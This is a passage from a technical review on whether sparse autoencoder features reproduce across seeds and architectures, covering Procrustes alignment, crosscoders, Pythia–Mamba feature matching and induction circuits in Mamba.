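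Seeds could matter in the same way even when the dictionary size is fixed. A dictionary of seven latents has room for the three colours, the three shapes and one combination of colour and shape. If all nine combinations are equally common, none is a better choice than the others, so training with different seeds may produce latents for different combinations.

The cut-off of 0.7 also comes from Leask and colleagues, who used it to separate new latents from redundant ones on GPT-2, but used 0.4 for Gemma 2. In the colour example, if "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, with each of them. A "blue square" latent would then narrowly pass the 0.7 cut-off and, awkwardly, count as a reappearance of "blue". Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off left fewer features stable but didn't change which types of SAE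 were more stable than others.

A high cosine between two latents also doesn't guarantee that they affect the network in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine and how many pass a test on the network's output.

The conference abstract by Gerasimov and colleagues recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The experiment with a random GPT-2 supports the null check well, but the filter is riskier. In the synthetic model, it would have removed most latents for the 20 features in the plane, although those features were real. It might remove latents for a network's days-of-the-week features for the same reason.

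### Dictionaries built to agree

One proposed remedy is to pool latents from many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder vectors of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates to initialize a new SAE. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. On standard SAE benchmarks, it scored slightly higher on two measures and slightly lower on two others. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible vectors did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same length of time.

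During that brief training, some latents in the pooled SAE moved toward directions that reappear less often across seeds. Less stable directions therefore seem to help reconstruction, though each contributes little.

The evidence for reproducibility in a pooled dictionary comes from the independent runs used to build it. Two dictionaries pooled from the same runs would agree because they share sources. It would be fairer to build one dictionary from half of the seeds and another from the other half, then compare them.

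Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead restrict where decoder vectors can point. They first group a network's activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster averages in a table $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows small deviations. Every decoder vector therefore stays close to a weighted average of real activations. On DINOv2, an image network, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Both explained about 89% of the variance.

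Much of this agreement may exist before training begins. In the published pseudocode, $\Lambda$ starts at zero and each row of $W$ selects one cluster average, so runs that share $C$ start with the same decoder vectors. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the final agreement largely reflects this shared start, and that the restriction didn't make runs from different starts converge faster. Gemma Scope has the same problem, since every SAE in it started from one seed.

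The average cosine may also be higher because archetypal decoder vectors tend to point in similar directions. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary and 142 for the TopK one. On the usual definition, the average squared cosine between a decoder vector and the dictionary's main direction is the inverse of the stable rank, which is 0.17 for the archetypal SAE and 0.007 for TopK. Unrelated archetypal latents can therefore have fairly high cosines, so 0.927 needs its own null baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every stability score against a baseline from random dictionaries.

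Archetypal SAEs can still be useful. In Fel and colleagues' test on collages of known objects, these SAEs identified the objects with 94 to 96% accuracy, compared with 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs. But when a method fixes part of the result in advance, agreement on that part isn't evidence of convergence. An SAE with a completely fixed decoder would score a perfect 1 without learning anything. A test of whether archetypal SAEs converge would need to give each run its own cluster averages and starting weights, then check whether the dictionaries become more similar during training.

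## Features of separately trained models compared up to a rotation

Retraining the network, and not only the SAE, makes the cosine similarity between decoder vectors unreliable, because the new network may represent the same features in different directions.

Suppose network A has two dimensions and two features, with the question feature in the direction $(1,0)$ and the French feature in the direction $(0,1)$. Network B has learned the same features, but its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(x,y)$ in A becomes $(-y,x)$ in B. B's question direction is therefore $(0,1)$ and its French direction is $(-1,0)$. If a token has the activation $(3,2)$ in A, it has $(-2,3)$ in B, and in both networks the latents have the values 3 for questions and 2 for French. The latents match in this way on every input, so the two question latents have a correlation of 1 even though the cosine between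 their directions is 0.

A search for the highest cosine would wrongly match B's question direction with A's French direction, because the two are identical. Applying A's SAE to B's activations also fails. On this token, A's question latent computes −2, which ReLU sets to zero, and its French latent computes 3, so the reconstruction is $(0,3)$ instead of $(-2,3)$.

Correlating activations avoids the problem, and Wang, Ge and colleagues used this method to compare two Pythia models trained from different seeds. But it doesn't show whether the features have the same geometric arrangement in both networks, or provide a way to transfer an SAE from one to the other. Doing either requires an estimate of the rotation.

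### Fitting the rotation

The usual method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Run the same $n$ tokens through both networks and store the activations as the rows of two tables, $A$ and $B$, after subtracting each column's average. Row 17 of both tables must come from the same token in the same text. The method then looks for

$$R^\star=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert BR-A\rVert_F .$$

The condition $R^\top R=I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave lengths and angles unchanged. The exact solution is $R^\star=UV^\top$, where $B^\top A=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the product of the two tables. In the example above, $R^\star$ rotates B's activations back by 90 degrees, so A's SAE works on them again.

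A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so fitting one can make unrelated features look similar. Suppose one table of random numbers is rotated to fit another, unrelated table, and both are then flattened into vectors. When the number of tokens $n$ is much larger than the dimension $d$, the cosine between them is roughly $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=512$, that is 0.08 for 65,536 tokens and 0.27 for 5,120. With only 100 tokens, the cosine is above 0.9. The same rotation would give a cosine of about zero on tokens not used in the fit, so a Procrustes result needs held-out inputs.

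Looser maps need even more caution, because a closer fit is not necessarily a better correspondence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models that were each trained on a different language. A search for the matching text in the other model succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time with a single rotation. An affine map, which can also stretch and shear the space, fitted the activations more closely (an average squared error of 0.439, versus 0.689 for the rotation) but retrieved fewer correct matches.

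Testing on held-out inputs guards against overfitting the rotation, but it doesn't show how much similarity to expect from networks trained in the same way. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual training, addresses both problems by fitting the rotation on one set of English words, measuring disagreement on other concepts, and subtracting the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. A study of convergence would also need a lower reference point. It could use the shuffled baseline of Gröger and colleagues, refitting the rotation after each shuffle.

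### Nine Pythia models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied Procrustes alignment to nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. He trained an SAE on the first model's residual stream and applied it to the other eight, first directly and then after rotating their activations. The models are very small, and McCann is an independent researcher who worked on a single consumer graphics card. The ranges in the table cover seven places in the network.

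| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

A negative explained variance means that the SAE did worse than always guessing the average activation. This happened at every point from the third layer's output onward.

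Using the same SAE to read both models is an advantage, because disagreement between SAE seeds can't affect the result. McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to a rotation. The reconstructions seem to support this, but the correlations support it much less, since in most of the places tested, the majority of latents still fired quite differently in the two models.

The correlations are also better evidence than the reconstruction scores. In a second experiment, on tiny transformers trained to match brackets, McCann fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from other seeds. McCann uses the noise to show how badly transfer fails without rotation, but the result also shows that an SAE can score almost as well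 on input that contains no features, provided its mean and covariance match those of real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore reflect little more than matching covariance. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia and describes no test of the rotation on held-out text.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. He also trained a separate SAE on each model and matched their decoder vectors without rotating them. At Pythia's intermediate layers, the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. He infers that the decoders align across seeds while the encoders do not. But an SAE's encoder reads from the same space its decoder writes to, so a rotation between seeds would affect both. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would reduce the cosines between learned decoder vectors to chance level, where the best match is only about 0.2.

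The SAEs may have started from the same weights and changed little during training. McCann took his Pythia activations from 65,536 tokens of text, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. If so, the high cosines have the same cause as those in Gemma Scope, and the latents may be poorly trained.

McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE from one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after rotation. He cautions that this is a single pair at one layer. The result suggests that a network can end up with different axes from its own earlier checkpoint, so a low cosine between two models is not evidence that they are unrelated.

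### Are the axes random?

McCann also makes the stronger claim that the rotation between two seeds is uniformly random. The average distance between $R$ and the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$. The eigenvalues of $R$, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes, also had the distribution expected for a random rotation.

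These tests are weaker than they look. They count all 512 directions equally, although noise largely determines the fit in directions where activations hardly vary. The statistical test on the eigenvalues gave a p-value of about 1 in each of the 56 comparisons, whereas a well-calibrated test would give values spread between 0 and 1. The test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation spread out more evenly than independent draws. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post about the same experiments, McCann asks readers to examine this claim in particular.

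De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, that the axes are not completely arbitrary. They compared Pythia-160M with eleven other language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. They used part of a set of 627 sentences to pair each unit of one model with its most correlated unit in the other, then measured the correlation on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for models of different designs.

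*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a possible reason why a small part of the agreement between models exists without a rotation. Under its definitions, two networks' layers are weakly aligned if an affine map takes one to the other, and strongly aligned if their individual axes match up to scale. Its main theorem is that if two adjacent layers are weakly aligned and the task is hard enough, strong alignment follows. The language models that de Varda and colleagues studied fall far short of strong alignment, since a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the models' own axes. Comparing directions therefore still requires a rotation.

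### Comparing the arrangement of features

Another approach uses measures that a rotation doesn't change. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses such measures to compare pairs of language models with the same tokenizer, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. McCann mistakenly lists this study among those that rely on the cosine between decoder vectors.

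Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly, then compared the decoder vectors of the paired latents in two ways. Representational similarity analysis computes the distance between every two latents within each model and rank-correlates the two lists of distances. If "king" is closer to "queen" than to "Tuesday" in both models, the score rises. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation has to be fitted. Using distances also allows comparisons between models of different widths, which the plain Procrustes formula can't do. The second measure, SVCCA, keeps the main directions of each set of vectors and then applies CCA, as Morcos and colleagues did. It also allows linear maps other than rotations, and it can overfit because it fits weighted sums to the data.

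Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several model pairs, but only for selected latents. They removed latent pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, which raised the scores considerably, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five most activating tokens. The result therefore applies to latents that already have a recognisable partner, and gives little indication of how many do.

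The null baseline pairs the same latents at random. Beating it shows that the pairing carries information, but two networks could beat it just because both place latents for related words close together. The models in each pair also differ in size or version, not just in seed, so there is no estimate of how similar two runs of the same model would be.

### One dictionary for several models

All these methods look for a correspondence after training separate dictionaries, or carry one model's dictionary over to another. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models from the start. In the version that *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, each latent computes one activation from both models' activations $a^{(A)}$ and $a^{(B)}$ on the same token, and each model has its own decoder:

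$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(A)}a^{(A)}+W_{\text{enc}}^{(B)}a^{(B)}+b\right),\qquad \hat a^{(m)}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)}f+b^{(m)} .$$

A crosscoder latent has one decoder vector for each of the two models. These vectors need not point in similar directions, so the crosscoder needs no rotation. Researchers usually call a latent shared if both vectors are long, and specific to one model if its vector for the other model is close to zero.

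The weakness is that a shared latent has the same activation for both models by construction. Training can also favor shared latents over model-specific ones. Suppose model A has a feature for French questions, model B has one for questions in any language, and the crosscoder can have only a few latents active at a time. With one latent for each feature, a French question activates two. The crosscoder could instead use one latent for French questions, with a decoder vector in both models, and another for all other questions in B. This reconstructs both models just as well, with at most one active latent. The crosscoder would then show a shared feature for French questions, although B has no such feature.

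Related methods impose the sharing more directly. *SharedSAE* (2026) sums the models' normalised latent activations and selects one set of active latents for all of them. Half the time during training, it makes the selection using only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works for one model alone. *SPARC* (2025) uses a similar rule and states that it "structurally enforces shared activation patterns". *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* instead trains a dictionary to reconstruct any model's activations from any other's. This imposes the stricter condition that each latent be predictable from one model alone, but the objective still rewards whatever the models have in common.

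*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several models' activations into a common space and trains an SAE there on data from four of them. The SAE left 13 to 15% of the variance unexplained for those four and 11% for a fifth, OLMo, which it wasn't trained on. This shows that the SAE isn't limited to its training models, although the translation into the common space may account for much of the agreement. McCann's noise test is also a reason not to rely on reconstruction alone.

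Controls for crosscoders should also include pairs of models for which the correct result is known. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained 12 crosscoders on two identical copies of a model, and none produced any model-specific features. When they compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, the model-specific features recurred across seeds, but removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of similar size. Testing for false shared features would require the opposite control, such as pairing a trained network with an untrained one and counting the latents classified as shared.

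### What counts as the same feature

The methods use "the same feature" in different senses, so their results can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Method | Two features are the same if | What the method takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine after Procrustes | Their directions coincide after one rotation of the whole space | That a single rotation relates the two spaces |
| SAE transfer after Procrustes | One latent fires on the same tokens in both models | That the first model's dictionary suits the second |
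| Lan and colleagues | They fire together and have similar relations to other features | That each feature has a partner |
| Crosscoder | One latent helps to reconstruct both models | That sharing isn't a product of joint training |

In his forum post, McCann defines two seeds as having the same feature if some rotation matches their residual spaces. This condition applies to whole spaces, so it can't identify which individual features the models share. Two spaces may match closely overall even if a rare feature exists in only one of them. The rotation also doesn't determine which latents an SAE will learn. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on the same network can learn different directions within the same subspace.

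*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that comparing latents by direction and by activation can give opposite answers, even for two SAEs that perfectly reconstruct the same network's activations. Two latents can have the same decoder vector but never fire together, for instance if one handles a feature in English text and the other handles it in French. Two latents can also always fire together but write in perpendicular directions.

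Suvorikova and colleagues add a third criterion, how removing each latent changes the network's output. If the rest of the network is linear, the causal similarity of two latents is the product of how much they fire together and the cosine between their decoder vectors after the network transforms them into output scores. They apply this criterion only to SAEs on the same network, but it could be especially useful for separate networks. Two models with the same tokenizer score the same list of tokens, so researchers could compare the effects of their latents directly, without fitting a rotation.

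## Pythia and Mamba compared against two seed controls

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, with a second transformer of the same design, and with itself using a second set of SAEs. The last two comparisons were controls to separate the effect of a new architecture from the effects of a new model seed and a new SAE.

The main models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, were both trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. A Pythia layer uses attention to move information between tokens and a separate feed-forward block to process each token on its own. A Mamba layer does both in one block, and the model has 24 layers to Pythia's 12.

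Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer, which gives 294,912 latents for Pythia and 589,824 for Mamba. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and computed each Pythia latent's MPPC, $\max_j r_{ij}$, where $i$ is the Pythia latent and $j$ ranges over the Mamba latents of all layers.

### Most of the disagreement appears with a new SAE

The preprint and the conference paper report different averages because they use different test text. In the preprint, which uses OpenWebText, Wang and colleagues found a mean MPPC of 0.81 for new SAEs on the same Pythia, 0.76 for a second Pythia and 0.74 for Mamba. In the conference paper, which uses SlimPajama, the corresponding means are 0.806, 0.725 and 0.681.

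The preprint's score for Mamba is 0.26 below the perfect score of 1. Retraining only the SAEs accounts for 0.19 of this shortfall, changing the model seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds another 0.02. In the conference version, the shortfall is 0.319, and the same three changes contribute 0.194, 0.081 and 0.044. In both versions, most of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba also appears between two sets of SAEs trained on a single network.

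These scores are far above chance. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. From 16 repetitions, they estimated that the mean MPPC with random SAEs would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

Neurons matched much less closely than latents. The mean between Pythia's feed-forward neurons and the closest equivalent in Mamba was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of neurons had a partner above 0.4, while more than 55% of SAE latents had one above 0.7. The preprint describes the neurons as having almost no similarity, which is too strong given these numbers. Still, the result is consistent with the small share of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2.

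### Why the differences don't simply add up

Subtracting the means assumes that each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else has changed. Correlations often multiply instead. For example, if signal B is a noisy copy of A, and C is a noisy copy of B with independent noise, the correlation between A and C is the A–B correlation times the B–C correlation. If the effects here multiply in this way, a new SAE multiplies the correlation by 0.806, a new model seed by a further 0.90 and a new architecture by a further 0.94. The SAE then accounts for 56% of the loss on a logarithmic scale, compared with 61% by subtraction. The order of the three effects is the same under both methods.

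A more serious problem is that the SAE seed control uses only Pythia. SAEs trained on Mamba may be more or less reproducible than SAEs trained on Pythia. If the agreement between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Mamba model were below 0.806, part of the 0.044 that subtraction assigns to the architecture would come from SAE training. Measuring this would require a second set of SAEs trained on Mamba.

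Each condition also rests on only one trained model, a Mamba in one and an additional Pythia in the other. The hundreds of thousands of latents make the averages precise for these networks, but don't show how much they would vary with another seed. A third Pythia could conceivably score 0.70 or 0.75, and a gap of 0.044 would then be within the normal variation between seeds.

Wang and colleagues did repeat the experiment in several other settings:

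| Setting | New SAE seed | New model seed | Mamba | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText as test text | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Computer code as test text | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.037 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.055 |

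Halving or doubling the sparsity penalty changed the gap by no more than 0.002. Mamba always scored slightly below the second Pythia, and the SAE seed always accounted for more than half of the shortfall. But these repetitions don't replace additional seeds, because most of them use the same three small models.

Two rows need some caution. The SAE seed score for computer code matches the one for SlimPajama to three decimals, which is possible but unlikely for such different texts. For the large models, the second transformer is Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release of the same model. Wang and colleagues call it a "training variant" and don't say whether its starting weights were different. If they were the same, this comparison would not rule out inherited weights.

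### Differences for individual features

Because an average can hide a group of features that one architecture lacks, Wang and colleagues subtracted each Pythia latent's MPPC with the second Pythia from its MPPC with Mamba. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents. For 90%, the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07.

If the remaining 10% is split equally between the two ends, about 15,000 Pythia latents score more than 0.23 lower against Mamba than against the second Pythia. These would be the natural candidates for features that depend on attention. But a difference this large can also arise by chance, if the SAEs on the second Pythia happened to find a feature that the SAEs on Mamba missed. Scoring each latent against two additional Pythia models and comparing the results would show how often such differences occur when the architecture is the same.

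Matched features also tend to lie at the same relative depth. The best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia is most often near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. The exception is Pythia's last layer, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the SAE is of lower quality. The search ignores depth, so this pattern is some evidence that the matches reflect more than chance similarities between latents.

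### Twice as many layers to search

Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so each Pythia feature has twice as many candidate matches there. Doubling the number of random candidates would raise the best score only slightly. The larger concern is that residual streams carry many features through several layers, so SAEs on neighbouring layers get separate chances to find the same feature. Suppose an SAE at the right depth has a 60% chance of containing a close match for a given Pythia feature. If Mamba has two layers at that depth and their SAEs succeed independently, the chance that at least one contains a match is 84%. Mamba could then score nearly as well as the second Pythia even if each of its SAEs were considerably less likely to contain a match. A fairer comparison would search only 12 of the 24 Mamba layers.

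Searching in the other direction removes Mamba's advantage but introduces a different problem. Wang and colleagues also took each Mamba latent and looked for its best partner in Pythia, and they added a third architecture, RWKV-169M, a recurrent network with some features of a transformer. Each row of the table gives the mean MPPC for the latents of one model:

| Latents from | Best partner in Pythia | Best partner in Mamba | Best partner in RWKV |
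|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (second seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

Mamba's latents matched Pythia better than Pythia's latents matched Mamba, although Mamba's had half as many candidates to match with. They also scored higher than one Pythia's latents did when matched with the other's. Wang and colleagues explain the result by the kinds of features in each model. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, so a larger share of its latents are simple ones, which match well everywhere. The higher score does not mean that Mamba resembles Pythia more than a second Pythia does.

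Scores can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows, and only the first row has a seed control. The right control for the second row would be another Mamba model trained from a different seed.

The RWKV scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings nearly carry over to RWKV, but they caution that its lower scores may come from SAE training. They therefore don't rank the architectures by similarity. RWKV's latents have poor matches in both other models, although Mamba's latents have good matches in RWKV. One explanation is that many latents in RWKV's SAEs would not recur even in a second set of SAEs trained on RWKV.

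### Simple features have the closest matches

More than a quarter of Pythia's latents have a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs by hand and found that most responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a letter or a suffix. Both models use the same tokenizer, so a latent for a particular token can fire at exactly the same places in both.

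These features are weak evidence for a common solution to language modelling. Even an untrained network gives each token its own vector at the input and passes it along the residual stream, so SAEs might find matching single-token latents in two untrained networks. The random baseline doesn't test this, because it uses random SAE latents rather than an untrained network.

Many pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 shared a more abstract theme. In one pair with a correlation below 0.4, the Pythia latent responded to certain kinds of intellectual works, and its Mamba partner responded to long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents for the same broad theme may respond to the same passages but with different strengths, which lowers the correlation.

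The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that two latents fire on exactly the same small set of tokens, with strengths that have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ but are otherwise unrelated. Because both are zero almost everywhere else, their correlation is approximately

$$r\approx\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

If the strengths always equal $m$, the correlation is 1. If their standard deviation is as large as their mean, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the latents still fire at exactly the same times. A comma latent probably fires with similar strength on most commas, while the strength of a latent for literary works may vary a lot between passages.

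To test the link with complexity, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate each latent based on ten short passages that strongly activated it. The scale ran from 1, for a single token, to 5, for a common theme in very different contexts. Hardly any latents received a 5. Simpler latents had higher MPPCs both with Mamba and with the second Pythia. With new SAEs on the same Pythia, the relationship was weaker, and latents rated 1 had lower MPPCs on average than those rated 2.

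A second rating measured how consistently the passages followed one pattern. Most latents with an MPPC below about 0.2 had no recognisable pattern, while most above it did. This boundary is close to the random baseline of 0.196, so the latents without a clear meaning are largely those that match no better than chance.

These automatic ratings are imprecise. Wang and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 64 latents for complexity and 32 for consistency. The automatic ratings explained 29% of the variation in human complexity ratings and 17% in human consistency ratings (correlations of about 0.54 and 0.41). The general trend may still be right because it averages over many latents, but the rating of any single latent is unreliable.

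Because complexity affects MPPC, it helps to compare each latent's score with Mamba to its own score in the model seed control. Suppose that a latent for a complex theme has an MPPC of 0.45 with Mamba and 0.47 with the second Pythia. The feature is then hard to match in any other network, and the architecture has little to do with it. Someone who saw only the Mamba score might conclude that Mamba lacks the feature.

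Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low score may mean that the feature is either absent or complex. They expect crosscoders to have a similar problem. A crosscoder may learn two latents for one concept because the two models respond most strongly to different examples. Each latent would then appear specific to one model.

### How Mamba repeats an earlier pair of tokens

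Networks can also share a procedure, and here researchers can test what causes the output instead of only measuring correlations. Wang and colleagues studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If token B comes right after token A in a text and A appears again later, a model with this ability predicts B.

Earlier research had traced induction in transformers to two attention heads in different layers:

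1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and adds its identity to B's residual stream. The stream now records that A came before B.
2. At the second A, an induction head searches for a position that follows an A. The query from the second A matches the key at B, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the parts that perform this function. They ran the model on a clean text and on a corrupted one in which another token replaced B. They then reran the clean text, but replaced one internal signal with its value from the corrupted run and let the change reach the output only along chosen paths. If B's score dropped sharply, that signal carried information the prediction needed.

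Wang and colleagues started with the state of each layer just before the second A, because anything the model remembers about the first pair through its state must be there. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points. These scores are logarithmic, so a drop of 8 points divides B's odds against a token with an unchanged score by about 3,000. Layer 20 was usually the next most important, with drops of 0.7 to 2.0. They call the other layers mostly irrelevant, but when the two A's were 64 or 128 tokens apart, replacing the state of layer 12 lowered the score by about 2, more than replacing that of layer 20.

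Information enters the state through a short convolution, which mixes the current token's input with the inputs of up to three tokens before it. Wang and colleagues patched the output of this convolution in layer 17 one position at a time. Only the position after B mattered. They then patched the separate inputs to the convolution at that position, and found that the prediction depended on both A and B. The table gives the average change in B's score over 128 random sequences:

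| Tokens between the two A's | State before the second A | Convolution output after B | Input from B | Input from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.65 | −9.69 | −9.11 | −8.27 |
| 16 | −8.09 | −11.25 | −15.17 | −9.44 |
| 32 | −8.73 | −16.84 | −13.95 | −11.35 |
| 64 | −10.16 | −10.64 | −13.71 | −9.07 |
| 128 | −8.44 | −9.13 | −9.50 | −8.96 |

The main steps in Mamba therefore all take place in layer 17. One token after B, the layer's convolution combines A and B. The layer writes the combination into its state, which carries it forward to the second A. There, the layer uses the current token to retrieve B from the state.

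Both networks link B to the token before it, store the link, and use the second A to look it up. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm. They acknowledge that this comparison is qualitative. Their patching results cover one Mamba model, and they take the transformer's circuit from earlier work. Unlike the comparison of latents, this one has no seed controls.

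### The off-by-one difference

Mamba stores the pair one token later than seems necessary. When the convolution reaches B, its window already includes A, so the layer could write the pair into its state immediately. Wang and colleagues call the delay "off by one" and could not explain it. They found it again in a task where the model must work out who receives an object. For a prompt such as "Then, Anna and Paul went to the shop. Paul gave a book to", the answer is Anna. Information about each name entered the state one token after the name.

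Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, had already observed the delay in a larger model. They tested Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, on prompts with three names. Most of the relevant information passed through layer 39, and patching separate parts of that layer's convolution showed that the convolution moved each name one position forward.

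They also confirmed the position by changing the input to layer 39's state space component. At the token after a name, they subtracted the average input for that name and added the average for another name. This changed the model's answer to the new name more than 95% of the time. The delay therefore occurs in two sizes of Mamba, though both come from the same developers and were trained on the same text.

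Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* because they trained small models of seven architectures on the same task. Each text listed 32 key-value pairs ("A 2 C 3 F 9" contains three) and then repeated one of the keys, and the model had to answer with the matching value. The transformer solved the task perfectly at all but the smallest width, and the best Mamba gave the correct answer an average probability of about 90%.

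Arora and colleagues tested where each model linked the key to its value by corrupting the key in the text and then restoring the original activation at one place in the network. In transformers, restoring it at the value's position before the second layer recovered the correct answer, as expected from a previous-token head. In Mamba, this had almost no effect, because the first layer usually linked the key and value by itself.

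They then looked inside the Mamba layers. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution in the first layer moved information about each key to the next key in the list. In "A 2 C 3", for example, it moved information about A to C, one position after A's value. Wang and colleagues had found the same delay, and this result extends it to models trained from scratch with several widths and learning rates. The tenth model moved the information to the value itself, in its second layer, so Mamba usually learns the delay but can learn the task without it.

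Mamba failed at this task when it had no convolution or when its convolution covered only the current token. In a second task, a random grammar generated the texts, and a key could be several tokens away from its value. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, using two layers and storing the link at the value, much like a transformer.

Mamba and transformers "implement the same algorithm" if the algorithm is described only as linking two tokens and looking one up later. In a more detailed description, they usually differ in the number of layers and in where they store the link, though removing one component from Mamba can make these details more similar. A match between features would not reveal such differences, because two networks can represent the same token pair but compute it in different ways.

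### An alignment of 99.98 percent

Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much closer agreement. They compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and classified 99.98% of Mamba's latents as aligned with a Pythia latent. They used one SAE for the middle of each network, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

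For each latent, they recorded only whether it fired on a token, not how strongly. If $a_m$ is the set of tokens on which Mamba latent $m$ fires, and $a_p$ is the same for Pythia latent $p$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(m,p)=\frac{|a_m\cap a_p|}{|a_m\cup a_p|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens, and 0 means that they never fire together. A latent's best partner is the one with which it has the highest score.

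Each of the 12,288 Mamba latents had a best score between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues called a latent aligned if its score was above 0.35. By that definition 12,285 latents were aligned, but none would be at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose 0.35 after looking at the range of scores, and they say their categories partition the data without a theoretical basis.

A score of 0.35 is also fairly low. If two latents each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 520 of them, the union contains 1,480 tokens and $J$ is 0.35. The typical "aligned" latent, if it fires as often as its partner, therefore fires without it on almost half of its tokens. Ignoring strengths should have made high scores easier for complex features, since latents that fire on the same tokens with different strengths still get a perfect score. Oddly, even single-token latents never scored above 0.412, although Wang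 and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for a quarter of their latents.

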